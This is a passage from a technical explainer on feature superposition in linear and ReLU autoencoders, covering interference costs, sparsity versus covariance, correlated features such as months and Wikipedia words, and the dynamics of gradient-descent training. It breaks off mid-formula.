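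For a linear model, sharing dimensions between features therefore never beats dropping features, and it is strictly worse when there is a clear gap between places m and m + 1 in the ranking. Without a gap, a shared code can be just as good as a dedicated one. This is a small correction to the usual claim, made by Elhage and colleagues, that it is never worthwhile for a linear model to represent more features than it has dimensions.

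A linear model trained on equal features will usually end up with a shared code, because dedicated codes don't achieve a lower loss. Prieto and colleagues point out that the squared lengths in the best tied linear model always add up to m, the number of dimensions. With the 400 features and 30 dimensions that Elhage and colleagues used to study equal features, the squared lengths therefore average 30/400 = 0.075. Nearly all 400 directions would overlap, and the table WᵀW could easily look like superposition. Elhage and colleagues observed something similar when features were dense. Their ReLU model then represented arbitrary directions in place of individual features, which happens in a linear model at every sparsity.

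"Toy Models of Superposition" also measures how much of a dimension each feature occupies, but this measure doesn't distinguish features arranged in triangles from the three linear directions above. The measure, called "feature dimensionality", divides |W_i|² by the sum of the squared projections of all features, including feature i, onto the direction of W_i. The paper found values of 2/3 for the triangles. If WᵀW is a projection, the divisor is always 1 and the measure reduces to |W_i|², so the three linear directions also score 2/3.

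The two cases differ in how well a decoder can recover the features. In the linear model with equal features, the recovery score R_i² equals the share P_ii, which averages m/n. For 400 features in 30 dimensions, that average would be about 0.075, so the model recovers a typical feature very poorly.

This limits linear superposition for independent features, whatever their importances and variances. For any encoder and any linear decoder, the best possible scores R_i² add up to at most m, so at most m/(1 − ε) features can have a score of at least 1 − ε. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, a linear decoder can recover at most about 11% more features than there are dimensions. Some superposition is possible even with a tolerance of 1%, because 100 equal features in 99 dimensions can each have a score of 0.99. The limit does not depend on sparsity, and only correlated features can exceed it.

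*The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) compared linear and ReLU models on toy features that were all alike. Each hidden dimension added to the best linear model removes the same amount of error, so its loss falls in a straight line, as v(n − m) implies. The ReLU model's loss fell much faster at first, and for very sparse features it dropped almost to zero with only a small fraction of the dimensions.

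Ties can also involve only some of the features. Features ranked above the tie get a dimension each, features below it get none, and only the tied features can share the remaining dimensions. With four features of equal variance, importances 2, 1, 1 and 1, and three dimensions, feature 1 must have its own dimension. The other three can form a triangle in the remaining two dimensions, or the model can drop one of them without increasing the loss.

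In a tied model, two features with the same product of importance and variance can't always share a dimension without increasing the loss. Suppose feature 1 has importance 1 and variance 4, feature 2 has importance 4 and variance 1, and the model has one dimension for both. Dropping either feature gives a loss of 4. An untied model can share the dimension and still have a loss of 4 by scaling the decoder's two outputs differently. A tied model that gives both features a squared length of 1/2 has a loss of 6.25, because the high-variance feature interferes with the high-importance one. The tied model's loss is lowest when it stores only one feature, either 1 or 2.

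## Why rarer overlaps do not make interference cheaper

The idea that rare features can share a dimension with almost no loss depends on comparing how often sharing helps with how often it fails. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda makes this comparison for an antipodal pair whose features are each present 1% of the time. The shared dimension is useful on about 2% of inputs and fails on only 0.01%.

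The arithmetic is correct, but Nanda adds that it applies "with ReLUs". His list of open research problems, *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, makes the reason clearer by distinguishing two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when feature A is present and feature B is not, and the model has to detect that B is absent despite the activity along their shared direction. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present. If the features are independent and each is present with probability p, alternating interference has a probability of about 2p and simultaneous interference has a probability of p². The ReLU models of Elhage and colleagues mostly remove alternating interference by rounding small outputs to zero. They fail on simultaneous interference, but this hardly matters when p is small.

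A purely linear model cannot round anything to zero, so alternating interference remains. In the earlier example of an antipodal pair, a text with only the French feature active gave an output of −1 for the dog feature. In general, whenever feature j is active, a tied linear model adds (W_i · W_j)x_j to the output of every feature i whose direction overlaps with W_j. Interference therefore occurs as often as the signal does. Shi and colleagues likewise note that sparsity makes this error less frequent, but that it does not require two active features.

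At p = 0.01, an average of 198 inputs in 10,000 contain exactly one of the two features and one input contains both. The intuition does not account for the 198 inputs that contain only one feature.

### The cost of one activation

For independent features with importance 1 and the same variance σ² (v in the earlier formulas), the loss of a tied linear model with the best bias was

L = σ² × [the sum of (1 − |W_i|²)² over all i, plus the sum of (W_i · W_j)² over all pairs with i ≠ j].

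The first sum is the loss from incomplete representation, or representation loss. It measures the part of a feature's variance that remains when the model reproduces the feature too weakly or not at all, so it falls as the model gains what Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. The second sum is the loss from interference.

Both costs are already present on inputs with a single active feature. If only feature j is active, with value x_j, and the means are zero, the total squared error is

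x_j² × [(1 − |W_j|²)² + the sum of (W_i · W_j)² over all i ≠ j].

If features j and k are both active, the squared error also contains a term with the product x_j x_k. This term can be large and of either sign, but it averages to zero because the features are independent and have mean zero. A joint activation therefore adds as much error, on average, as the same two activations on separate inputs, so making joint activations rarer does not by itself reduce the average error.

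The loss is thus a sum over features, where each term is how often the feature fires, times the average square of its value when it fires, times the bracket above. For a sparse sign, the first two factors are p and 1/p, so their product is always 1.

If the active values keep their size instead, sparsity does reduce the interference loss, which is probably part of why the intuition is appealing. But as with the toy data, sparsity only changes the common factor σ². The representation loss shrinks by the same factor, because a model loses little by dropping a feature that is rarely present, so the model can still trade one loss for the other only at the same rate.

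A small calculation gives the rate. Let feature 1 have a dimension to itself, with W_1 = 1, and add feature 2 to the same dimension with W_2 = −t. As t grows from 0, the representation cost falls from 1 to (1 − t²)², a saving of 2t² − t⁴, and the interference cost rises to 2t². The total is

L/σ² = 1 + t⁴.

To leading order, the added interference exactly cancels the gain in representation, and the t⁴ term makes the result slightly worse. The total loss is 1.0625 at t = 0.5 and 2 at t = 1.

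Interference would add only p times as much to the loss if the overlap mattered only when the other feature was active. The total loss would then be (1 − t²)² + 2pt², which is lowest at t² = 1 − p. At p = 0.01, the model would store both features at almost full strength, and its loss would be 0.02 instead of 1. A reduction this large requires a nonlinear step such as a ReLU, which treats small false outputs differently from large true ones.

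### Two features in one dimension

Going through the input patterns one at a time shows where the error comes from. Take two independent sparse signs of equal importance, one hidden dimension and a tied decoder without a bias, which is optimal here because the means are zero. There are three codes to compare:

- The dedicated code W = (1, 0) returns feature 1 perfectly and always outputs 0 for feature 2.
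- The scaled shared code W = (1, −1)/√2 returns half of each feature.
- The unscaled shared code W = (1, −1) is the antipodal pair at full strength.

At p = 1, both features are always 1 or −1. The dedicated code has a squared error of 1 on every input. The scaled shared code has an error of 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so its average error is 1. The unscaled code has an error of 2 on every input.

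At p = 0.01, an active feature has the value 10 or −10. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with the value 10, so the correct outputs are 10 and 0. The scaled shared code outputs 5 and −5. Each output is wrong by 5, and the squared errors add up to 50. The unscaled code outputs 10 and −10, which is correct for feature 1 but gives a squared error of 100 for feature 2.

| Active features at p = 0.01 | Probability | Error of (1, 0) | Error of (1, −1)/√2 | Error of (1, −1) |
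|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | 0.99% | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Only feature 2 | 0.99% | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Both, same sign | 0.005% | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Both, opposite signs | 0.005% | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Average over all inputs | | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The averages are the same as at p = 1. For the scaled shared code, single activations contribute 0.0198 × 50 = 0.99 and joint activations contribute 0.00005 × 200 = 0.01. For any p, the two contributions are 1 − p and p, so sparsity shifts error from joint activations to single ones without reducing the total.

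The formula with two sums gives the same totals. The dedicated code has a representation loss of 1 and an interference loss of 0. The scaled shared code has 0.5 of each. The unscaled code has a representation loss of 0 and an interference loss of 2, the same total as a model that always outputs zero.

The intuition fails even in its most favourable case, when the two features never fire together. Suppose that with probability 2p exactly one feature fires, that either is equally likely to fire, and that the sign is random as before. The variances are still 1 and the covariance is still 0. The scaled shared code now has an error of 1/(2p) with probability 2p, which again averages to 1, so eliminating joint activations has not changed the loss.

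This result does not depend on random signs, which let joint activations cancel when their signs are opposite. The features in the example from Shi and colleagues are 0 or 1, so they cannot cancel this way. With the best linear decoder, which now needs a bias, both outputs of the antipodal pair are wrong by (x_1 + x_2)/2 − p. At p = 0.01, inputs with exactly one active feature account for 96% of the average squared error, and joint activations for only 2%. The other 2% comes from the many inputs with neither feature active, on which the bias makes both outputs slightly too high.

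So far the shared code has matched the dedicated one because the two features are equally important. If feature 2 has importance 0.7 instead, the dedicated code's loss falls to 0.7, while the scaled shared code's loss is (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. No code in between has a lower loss than the dedicated one, because the best linear model keeps only the feature with the larger product of importance and variance. The activation probability affects neither loss, so the difference is 0.15 whether the features are active together on every input or on one in a trillion. With importances of 1 and 0.99, the difference shrinks to 0.005, but the dedicated code still has the lower loss at any level of sparsity.

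### A thousand features in a hundred dimensions

Interference does not become negligible in higher dimensions, even though there is room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles. Shi and colleagues show this with two lower bounds for linear readouts of independent features with equal variance and importance.

The first bound is the minimum already derived for equal features, σ²(n − m), which holds for every linear encoder and decoder, tied or not. It also has a direct explanation in terms of the data. An encoder with m rows sends at least n − m mutually perpendicular directions of the input space to zero. The features vary by σ² along each of these lost directions, and this variation is uncorrelated with the hidden vector. A linear decoder can predict nothing from a quantity that is uncorrelated with its target. (With sparse features the two are still dependent, which is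 what a nonlinear decoder can use.)

The second bound is for a tied model whose feature directions all have length 1, so that every feature comes back at full strength. The representation cost is then zero and the whole loss is interference. The Gram matrix G = WᵀW has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The squared entries of G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum is smallest when m eigenvalues equal n/m, which gives

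m × (n/m)² = n²/m.

Subtracting the n diagonal ones leaves at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m for the sum of the squared overlaps, so the loss is at least σ²n(n − m)/m. Directions that reach this minimum form a unit-norm tight frame, which covers all m dimensions evenly. One example is three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart.

For n = 1,000 and m = 100, the bounds are 900σ² and 9,000σ². (One line of the survey gives the second formula without its factor n. The result would be 9σ², which is impossible because no linear readout can go below 900σ², and the survey's other formulas include the factor.)

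| Linear model with 1,000 features and 100 dimensions | Representation cost | Interference cost | Loss in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs the mean | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 features have a dimension each | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 1,000 evenly spread directions of squared length 0.1 | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| 1,000 evenly spread directions of length 1 | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Storing all thousand features at full strength gives nine times the error of storing none. The overlaps are small, with a root mean square of about 0.095, but each active feature overlaps with 999 others. The squares of those overlaps add up to 999 × 0.00901 = 9, so a single active feature adds nine times its own squared value to the error. Elhage and colleagues point out in a footnote that compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, is concerned with the largest single overlap,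 and nearly perpendicular directions do well by that measure. Squared error depends instead on the sum of all the squared overlaps, which no arrangement of the directions can bring below the bound.

Shortening the directions lowers the loss to 900σ², the minimum for any linear model. If the squared length is s, the loss divided by σ² is n(1 − s)² + s²n(n − m)/m, which is lowest at s = m/n. With two features and one dimension, the best s is 1/2, which gives the scaled shared code from before. Shi and colleagues reach the same minimum by keeping the encoder's directions at length 1 and optimising a separate decoder, which makes the loss n/m times smaller. Either way, the model reduces interference by returning only a tenth of each feature.

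Interference is high because the features are returned at full strength, not because the weights are tied. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the squared interference terms add up to at least n(n − m)/m for any linear readout, tied or untied, with M_ii = 1 for every feature. The diagonal entries of M then add up to n. Because M has rank at most m, the square of this sum is at most m times the sum of all squared entries, so the squared entries add up to at least n²/m. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of n gives the bound.

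Borobia and colleagues also warn that a readout can make interference look arbitrarily small by shrinking its outputs. In their example, three features lie along directions 120 degrees apart, and the readout returns a tenth of the first feature and a twentieth of each of the other two. The largest interference term is 0.05, but it becomes 0.5 once the readout scales each feature back to full strength. The squared-error loss already penalizes this shrinking. For features with variance 1, interference adds less than 0.01 to the loss, while shrinking the features adds 2.615. The total is 2.62, compared with 1 for the best linear model and 3 for a model that outputs zero.

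They also separate single from joint activations by deriving the average error of a full-strength linear readout when exactly s randomly chosen features are 1 and the rest are 0. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, their formula implies a total squared error of at least 9 with one active feature, 18 with two and 89 with ten. The minimum grows almost in proportion to the number of active features, and it is above zero even when only one is active.

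Placing the directions carefully reduces interference only slightly, because random directions are already close to the bound. Borobia and colleagues tested seven random codes of various shapes, with between 4.5 and 85 features per dimension. With the best full-strength linear readout for each code, the interference was at most 0.05% above the minimum. A simpler code reaches the minimum exactly by reusing the same m perpendicular directions. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, each feature then shares its direction with nine others. Nine overlaps of 1 add as much interference as 999 overlaps of 0.095, so the linear loss is the same for both codes. A nonlinear decoder can often tell sparse features apart when their directions are spread out, but no decoder could separate ten features that share one direction, however sparse they are.

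The input tokens of a language model (the words and word fragments it reads) are features that never coincide, since each position in a text holds exactly one token. Nanda mentions that GPT-2 Small stores about 50,000 possible tokens in 768 dimensions and can still tell them apart. If all tokens were equally common, the best purely linear reconstruction would recover only 768/49,999 of their variance, or about 1.5%. The true figure would be higher because real tokens differ greatly in frequency, not because they never occur together. Nanda suspects that GPT-2 distinguishes tokens partly through the softmax at its output, a nonlinear function that suppresses all but the highest scores.

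### When features do occur together

All the calculations above assume uncorrelated features. Prieto and colleagues show that interference between correlated features can be constructive, adding to the signal instead of distorting it. In a ReLU model they trained on words that occur together in Wikipedia text, "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas".

If the features vary along no more than m directions in total, the best tied linear model reconstructs all of them perfectly. After centring, the interference on feature i therefore equals (1 − |W_i|²)x_i, which is the part of the feature that its own signal does not return. For two identical features in one dimension, the code (1, 1)/√2 returns half of each feature from its own signal and half from the other feature's signal.

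Partial correlation gives a smaller benefit. If two features have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the code (1, 1)/√2 is wrong by (x_1 − x_2)/2 on the first feature and by the opposite amount on the second, so its loss is 1 − ρ. Suppose feature 1 is a sparse sign with p = 0.01, and feature 2 copies it on a random half of inputs and is an independent sparse sign on the rest. The correlation is 0.5, so the loss is 0.5, half the loss for independent features. The two features also fire together about 50 times as often as independent ones. Interference causes less loss here because the features coincide more, which is the opposite of what the intuition predicts. The same construction at p = 1 also gives a loss of 0.5, because the correlation is the same.

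## When changing sparsity also changes the covariance

In real data, sparser features usually also have a different covariance matrix, which can change the best linear model. How it changes depends on which of three largely unrelated things "sparser" means.

| Change to the features | Effect on the covariance matrix | Effect on the best linear model |
|---|---|---|
| They fire less often at the same strength | Variances fall | It may drop them |
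| They fire less often but more strongly, at the same variance | None | None |
| They stop firing together | Covariances become negative, unless the signs are random | It may fit more features into its dimensions |

Neuroscientists have separate names for rarity and exclusivity. *Lifetime sparseness* describes how selectively one unit responds across many stimuli, and *population sparseness* describes how few units respond to a single stimulus. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* calculates both with the same formula,

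(1 − (average response)² / (average squared response)) / (1 − 1/n),

where n is the number of stimuli or units. If a feature has the value a on a fraction p of many inputs and is otherwise zero, its lifetime sparseness is 1 − p, whatever a is. Its variance is p(1 − p)a², so two features can be equally sparse in this sense and still differ enormously in how much a linear model gains by storing them.

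### Rare features at fixed strength

Suppose a feature is +a or −a with total probability p and otherwise zero. Its variance is pa². The best linear model keeps the m features with the largest product of importance and variance, which for this feature is I × p × a², where I is its importance. If a stays fixed, a feature that becomes ten times rarer needs ten times the importance to keep the same rank.

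| Feature | Importance | p | Value when active | Variance | Importance × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare and important | 10 | 0.001 | ±1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| B: common and unimportant | 0.1 | 0.5 | ±1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| C: always active but weak | 10 | 1 | ±0.032 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| D: rare but strong | 10 | 0.001 | ±31.6 | 1 | 10 |

If the model has only one dimension for features A and B, it keeps B. An error on A adds 100 times as much to the loss as an equal error on B, but A is active 500 times less often. Dropping A therefore adds 0.01 to the loss, compared with 0.05 for dropping B. The model would keep A instead if A were active on more than one input in 200, or if its active values were larger than about 2.2.

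Feature C is active on every input, yet it loses to B by exactly the same margin as A does. Feature D is as rare as A, yet it easily beats B. This shows that the linear model drops A because A has low variance. Rarity matters only because it can lower a feature's variance.

A feature that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is the same at p = 0.001 and p = 0.999. A linear model with a bias is just as likely to drop a feature that is almost always present as one that is almost always absent, because the bias supplies the feature's average.

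Elhage and colleagues remark that the linear solution doesn't depend on sparsity, which is true when all features are equally sparse, as in most of their experiments. In one experiment they varied the sparsity of a single feature in a ReLU model with five features and two dimensions. When every feature had an activation probability of 0.05, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. As one feature became rarer, the other directions moved towards it, until the pentagon collapsed and the model dropped the rare feature. A linear model would drop that feature at the slightest reduction in its variance, because the other four would then have more variance and the model has only two dimensions. The size of the active values didn't change, so making the feature rarer also reduced its variance, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two on the ReLU model.

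The same loss of variance can hide rare groups in biological data. *Model-based dimensionality reduction for single-cell RNA-seq using generalized bilinear models* simulated two common and two rare cell types that differed only in two genes, and added 998 noise genes. PCA of the log-transformed data separated the common types from each other but could not pick out the rare ones. After the transformation, the two informative genes had much less variance than the leading components. The paper attributes the failure to the transformation, which shrank the signal relative to the noise, so PCA might have done better on the same rare cells with a different scaling.

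### Features that exclude one another

Exclusivity can help a linear model. Suppose every object is blue, red or yellow, with equal probability, and each colour is a feature that is 1 when present and 0 otherwise. Each feature has mean 1/3 and variance 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. Two colours never occur together, so the average of their product is 0 and their covariance is 0 − 1/9 = −1/9. In matrix form,

Σ = (1/3)(I − (1/3)11ᵀ),

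where 11ᵀ is the 3 × 3 matrix of ones. The three features always add up to 1, so they have no variance along the direction (1, 1, 1), and Σ has rank 2.

A linear model with two dimensions can therefore reconstruct all three features exactly. It uses

M = I − (1/3)11ᵀ and b = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3),

so M has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. In a tied model, the feature directions form the same 120-degree triangle as before. For a blue object, the input is (1, 0, 0) and M gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Adding the bias gives (1, 0, 0). Red and yellow work the same way by symmetry. More generally, the output for feature i is

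x'_i = x_i − (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/3 + 1/3,

which equals x_i whenever the three features add up to 1.

This condition does not require any feature to be zero. We can make a dense version by drawing three independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, subtracting their average from each, dividing by √3 and adding 1/3. The results have the same means and covariances as the colours, and they add up to 1. One draw might be (0.9, −0.4, 0.5). All three features are active on practically every input, and the same M and b reconstruct them without error.

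The bias is essential. Without it, a two-dimensional linear model has a loss of at least 1/3, because the second-moment matrix of the colours is (1/3)I, which has full rank. For comparison, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.

The benefit also shrinks when the colours become rare. Let r be the probability that an input contains no coloured object, with the three colours still equally likely when there is one. The sum of the features is now either 0 or 1, and the best two-dimensional linear model leaves a fraction r/(2 + r) of the variance unexplained.

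| Probability r that no colour is present | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 33.1% |

Three independent features of equal variance would leave 33.3% of the variance unexplained. Exclusivity barely helps a linear model when the features are very rare, because rare features hardly ever coincide anyway and their covariance is already close to zero.

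Variation in the features' strength also reduces the benefit. Elhage and colleagues built "anticorrelated feature sets", in which at most one feature is active at a time, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Even if one of three such features is always active, their sum varies, so the best two-dimensional linear model leaves 11% of the variance unexplained. If the signs are random, there is no benefit, as with the earlier pair of features that were never active together.

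Larger groups also save a smaller fraction of their dimensions. A group of k features in which exactly one is active at a time, always at strength 1, needs k − 1 dimensions. A pair such as "indoors" and "outdoors" fits into one dimension, since each feature is 1 minus the other, but a group of 100 still needs 99.

Two papers on language models treat exclusive features much more favourably. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that a model can superpose a group of features with little loss if at most one of them occurs at a time. In its ideal case, each group has its own subspace at right angles to the others, and superposition happens only within groups. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about short phrases. "Social security" and "prime factors" cannot occupy the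 same position in a text, so a model never has to represent both there.

Gurnee and colleagues rely on nonlinear functions to filter out the remaining alternating interference. A linear decoder can use the separate subspaces, but within each one, exclusivity alone saves at most one dimension. It saves the full dimension only if some weighted sum of the features, such as their plain sum, is constant.

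### Linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues classify features by the kind of decoder that can recover them. When a group of features is in superposition at a tolerance ε, some decoder reaches an R_i² of at least 1 − ε for all of them. A feature in the group is in *linear superposition* if some linear decoder also reaches 1 − ε for it, and in *non-linear superposition* if none does. One model can contain features of both kinds.

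The three colours are in linear superposition at any tolerance, since their directions overlap and R_i² is 1 for each. The earlier limit for independent features, whose scores add up to at most m, is a special case. The general limit comes from scaling every feature to variance 1, so that Σ becomes the correlation matrix. For any encoder with m dimensions and any linear decoder,

the sum of R_i² over all features ≤ the sum of the m largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix.

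These eigenvalues are the variances of the scaled data along its principal directions. Independent features have n eigenvalues of 1, so m dimensions allow a total score of m. The colours have eigenvalues 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so two dimensions allow a total score of 3.

The activation probability doesn't appear in this limit, but it can change the correlations. Elhage and colleagues also built correlated pairs whose two features are always active together, with independent values between 0 and 1. If the pair is active with probability p, the correlation works out as

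ρ = 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p).

The correlation ρ between the two features is 0 when they are always active (p = 1), 0.73 at p = 0.1 and close to 0.75 when they are very rare. The best linear model with one dimension for the pair recovers a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of each feature, which rises from 50% at p = 1 to 86% at p = 0.1. Here sparser features are easier for a linear model to compress because the two features are absent together on most inputs, but any dense pair with the same correlation would be just as easy to compress.

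Despite the 86% score, the decoder returns the same value for both features, so its output doesn't show which is larger on a given input. Prieto and colleagues note that PCA collapses such pairs onto indistinguishable points. The pair would count as linear superposition at a tolerance of 0.2 but not at 0.1, so any claim of linear superposition needs a stated tolerance.

### Twelve features in a circle

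Prieto and colleagues tested the effect of correlation on 12 synthetic features that stand for the months. To make one input, they chose a month, turned it into an angle θ on a circle and added a little noise. Feature k, at angle φ_k, then had the log-odds

β cos(θ − φ_k) + b

of being 1, and they drew each feature separately with the resulting probability. (Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of one half, and higher values mean higher probabilities.) Neighbouring months therefore tend to be active together and opposite months almost never are. The paper's default settings are β = 5 and b = −2, at which about four of the 12 features are active on a typical input. The features are strongly correlated but not especially sparse.

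They trained a linear and a ReLU autoencoder at widths from 2 to 12. At each width m, the linear model learned the projection onto the top m principal components, and at small widths the 12 feature directions lay around the circle in the data. The ReLU model had the same circular structure at widths below 6. From 6 to 10 it switched to antipodal pairs, which rely on the ReLU to remove negative interference. At width 12, each feature had its own direction, so there was no superposition.

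The covariance matrix may explain why the ReLU model's method changed. At the default settings, the best two-dimensional linear model recovers about 65% of each feature's variance, compared with 17% if the 12 features were independent. Adding four more dimensions raises the 65% only to about 83%. Much of the remaining variance comes from drawing each feature separately, and this randomness has no shared direction for a linear model to use.

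### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To get realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed common function words, took the 10,000 most frequent words that remained, and gave each a feature that is 1 if the word occurs in a chunk of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples. Their main model was the tied ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, and their baseline was a linear autoencoder.

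With a tight bottleneck of 200 dimensions, the ReLU model's word directions clustered clearly by meaning, into groups such as sports, proper names and verbs. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

They explain both effects by the size of the weights. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of stored features. In the best linear model, they add up to only m, the number of dimensions. For 4,000 words in 800 dimensions, the two sums would be about 4,000 and 800. Weight decay therefore favours the linear solution if the correlations are strong enough for that solution to reconstruct well. A tight bottleneck leaves room for little besides the strongest shared directions.

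However, clusters do not prove that the model recovers the words, since even words with R_i² below 0.3 clustered by meaning. The model can place a rare medical term among other medical terms because they occur together, yet fail to reconstruct whether that particular term is present.

The months formed a circle in a PCA of the data and in the directions that a model with 1,000 dimensions learned. A linear decoder recovered the months with R² = 0.98, and no two of their directions were at right angles. Prieto and colleagues conclude that the months are in linear superposition.

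Many words depend on both mechanisms. The model hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only active word, but the word's R_i² on real text was above 0.5. On 81% of the validation samples that contained it, the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

In a model with 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. That is 5.7 words per dimension in total, but fewer words than dimensions were linearly readable. Shi and colleagues point out that a group of features can meet the definition of superposition even if it is no larger than the number of dimensions, and they count recoverable features per dimension separately. By that count, recovering more words than dimensions depended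 on the ReLU in this model. The encoder was trained with a ReLU, so one trained for a linear decoder might make more words linearly readable.

Prieto and colleagues also varied the amount of text in each sample. Longer samples contained more active words, which made the data less sparse, but they also strengthened the correlations between words. Linear compression therefore worked better on the denser data. Fewer principal components were enough to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU model's output.

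The months can form a circle even when they don't occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which represent words as vectors learned from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They show that if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the principal directions are sines and cosines, and the leading pair places the months on a circle. At moderate embedding dimensions, the circle remained after they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the seasons and their co-occurrence with the months is enough to put the months in order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths for embeddings of musical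 chords.

A circle can also come from how a network computes its answer. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113 on data where no two numbers were correlated, and its representations still contained a circle. The network used the sine and cosine of an angle to do the addition. So a circle alone is not evidence of correlated inputs or of superposition.

### Do linear models use superposition?

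Elhage and colleagues write that it is never worthwhile for a linear model to represent more features than it has dimensions, while Prieto and colleagues describe linear superposition. Both are right about the cases they consider, apart from the small correction for ties. Elhage and colleagues' formula assumes uncorrelated features, so a linear model can store more of one feature only by storing less of another. Linear superposition relies on correlations between features, which let a linear decoder read overlapping directions well.

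The disagreement in the colour example is about what to count. Blue, red and yellow are three features, but the data vary along only two independent directions, since the third colour follows from the other two. The linear model uses superposition if we count features, because it fits three into two dimensions, but not if we count directions, because there are only two to store.

Either way, sparsity affects a linear model only through the covariance matrix. If we replaced the Wikipedia word vectors with Gaussian data that had the same means and covariances, the best linear decoder for any given encoder would stay the same, and so would its R_i² for every word. The 522 linearly readable words would remain linearly readable, even though nearly every word would be active in every sample. The ReLU decoder's scores for the other 4,073 words might change.

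## Training and finite data

Sparse and dense features with equal means and covariances have the same best linear models. Training usually uses small random batches from a limited data set, however, and it may stop before the network reaches the best weights. Sparsity has no effect on training with exact averages, but it adds noise when the averages are estimated from samples, so the model needs more data and more time.

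### Gradient descent on the exact loss

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a tied model with equal importances and the best bias, the loss is tr((I − G)Σ(I − G)), where G = WᵀW. A small change dW in the weights changes G by dWᵀW + WᵀdW. Substituting this into the loss and collecting terms gives the gradient

−2W[Σ(I − G) + (I − G)Σ].

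The data appear in this expression only as Σ. Suppose two models start from the same weights, and one trains on sparse features while the other trains on dense features with the same covariance. They take the same first step, so their weights remain equal, and the same is true of every later step. Unequal importances only add the fixed matrix D to the expression. If the model also learns its bias step by step, the gradient contains the means, which are equal too. The weights also stay equal under optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step using earlier gradients.

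In the toy data of Elhage and colleagues, the variance v shrinks as features get rarer. The gradient, −4vW(I − G), is proportional to v, so sparsity changes the speed of training but not its path. For one feature with its own dimension and a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent takes about 1,400 steps to raise the squared weight from 0.01 to 0.99 at p = 1, and about 35,000 at p = 0.01.

Correcting a wrong choice of feature takes even longer. Suppose the model with 20 features has stored feature 6 in a dimension that should go to feature 5. A small weight on feature 5 then grows at the rate 2v(I_5 − I_6), compared with 4vI_5 in an empty dimension. Since I_6 is 0.7 times I_5, the growth is almost seven times slower. Elhage and colleagues say that the linear solution does not depend on sparsity "if optimized well enough". This condition matters because an experimenter who stopped every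 run after 5,000 steps could find a difference between sparse and dense toy data that longer training would remove.

### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how linear networks with one or more hidden layers learn. When each training step is small and uses the whole training set, their equations depend on the data only through the second moments of the inputs and the second moments between inputs and target outputs. When the network is trained to reconstruct its inputs, these two sets of moments are the same.

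They solved the equations for whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Learning then splits into modes, each linking a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs with some strength s. A mode that starts from small weights stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly and levels off. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so strong modes come first. The error that training reduces is proportional to

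the sum of (s_α − a_α · b_α)² over all modes α, plus the sum of (a_α · b_β)² over all pairs with α ≠ β,

where a_α and b_α are the weights that connect mode α to the hidden layer on the input side and the output side.

When the task is to reconstruct whitened features, every s is 1. A tied model also has a_α = b_α = W_α, which turns the expression into the sum of feature benefit and interference that Elhage and colleagues use. The original derivation by Saxe and colleagues requires only that the inputs be whitened, so the formula already covered centred sparse features of equal variance. The inputs need not be Gaussian, and one of their own simulations used 32 fixed, mutually orthogonal input patterns.

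*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) takes the same approach to linear denoisers, which estimate a clean input from a noisy one. The data can follow any distribution, and the analysis uses only its mean and covariance.

### Estimating variances from a sample

A real training set contains N examples, and the model responds to the means and covariances of those examples, not to the true ones. If a feature has a known mean of zero, its estimated variance is the average of x² over the sample. The relative standard error of this estimate is

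√((κ − 1)/N),

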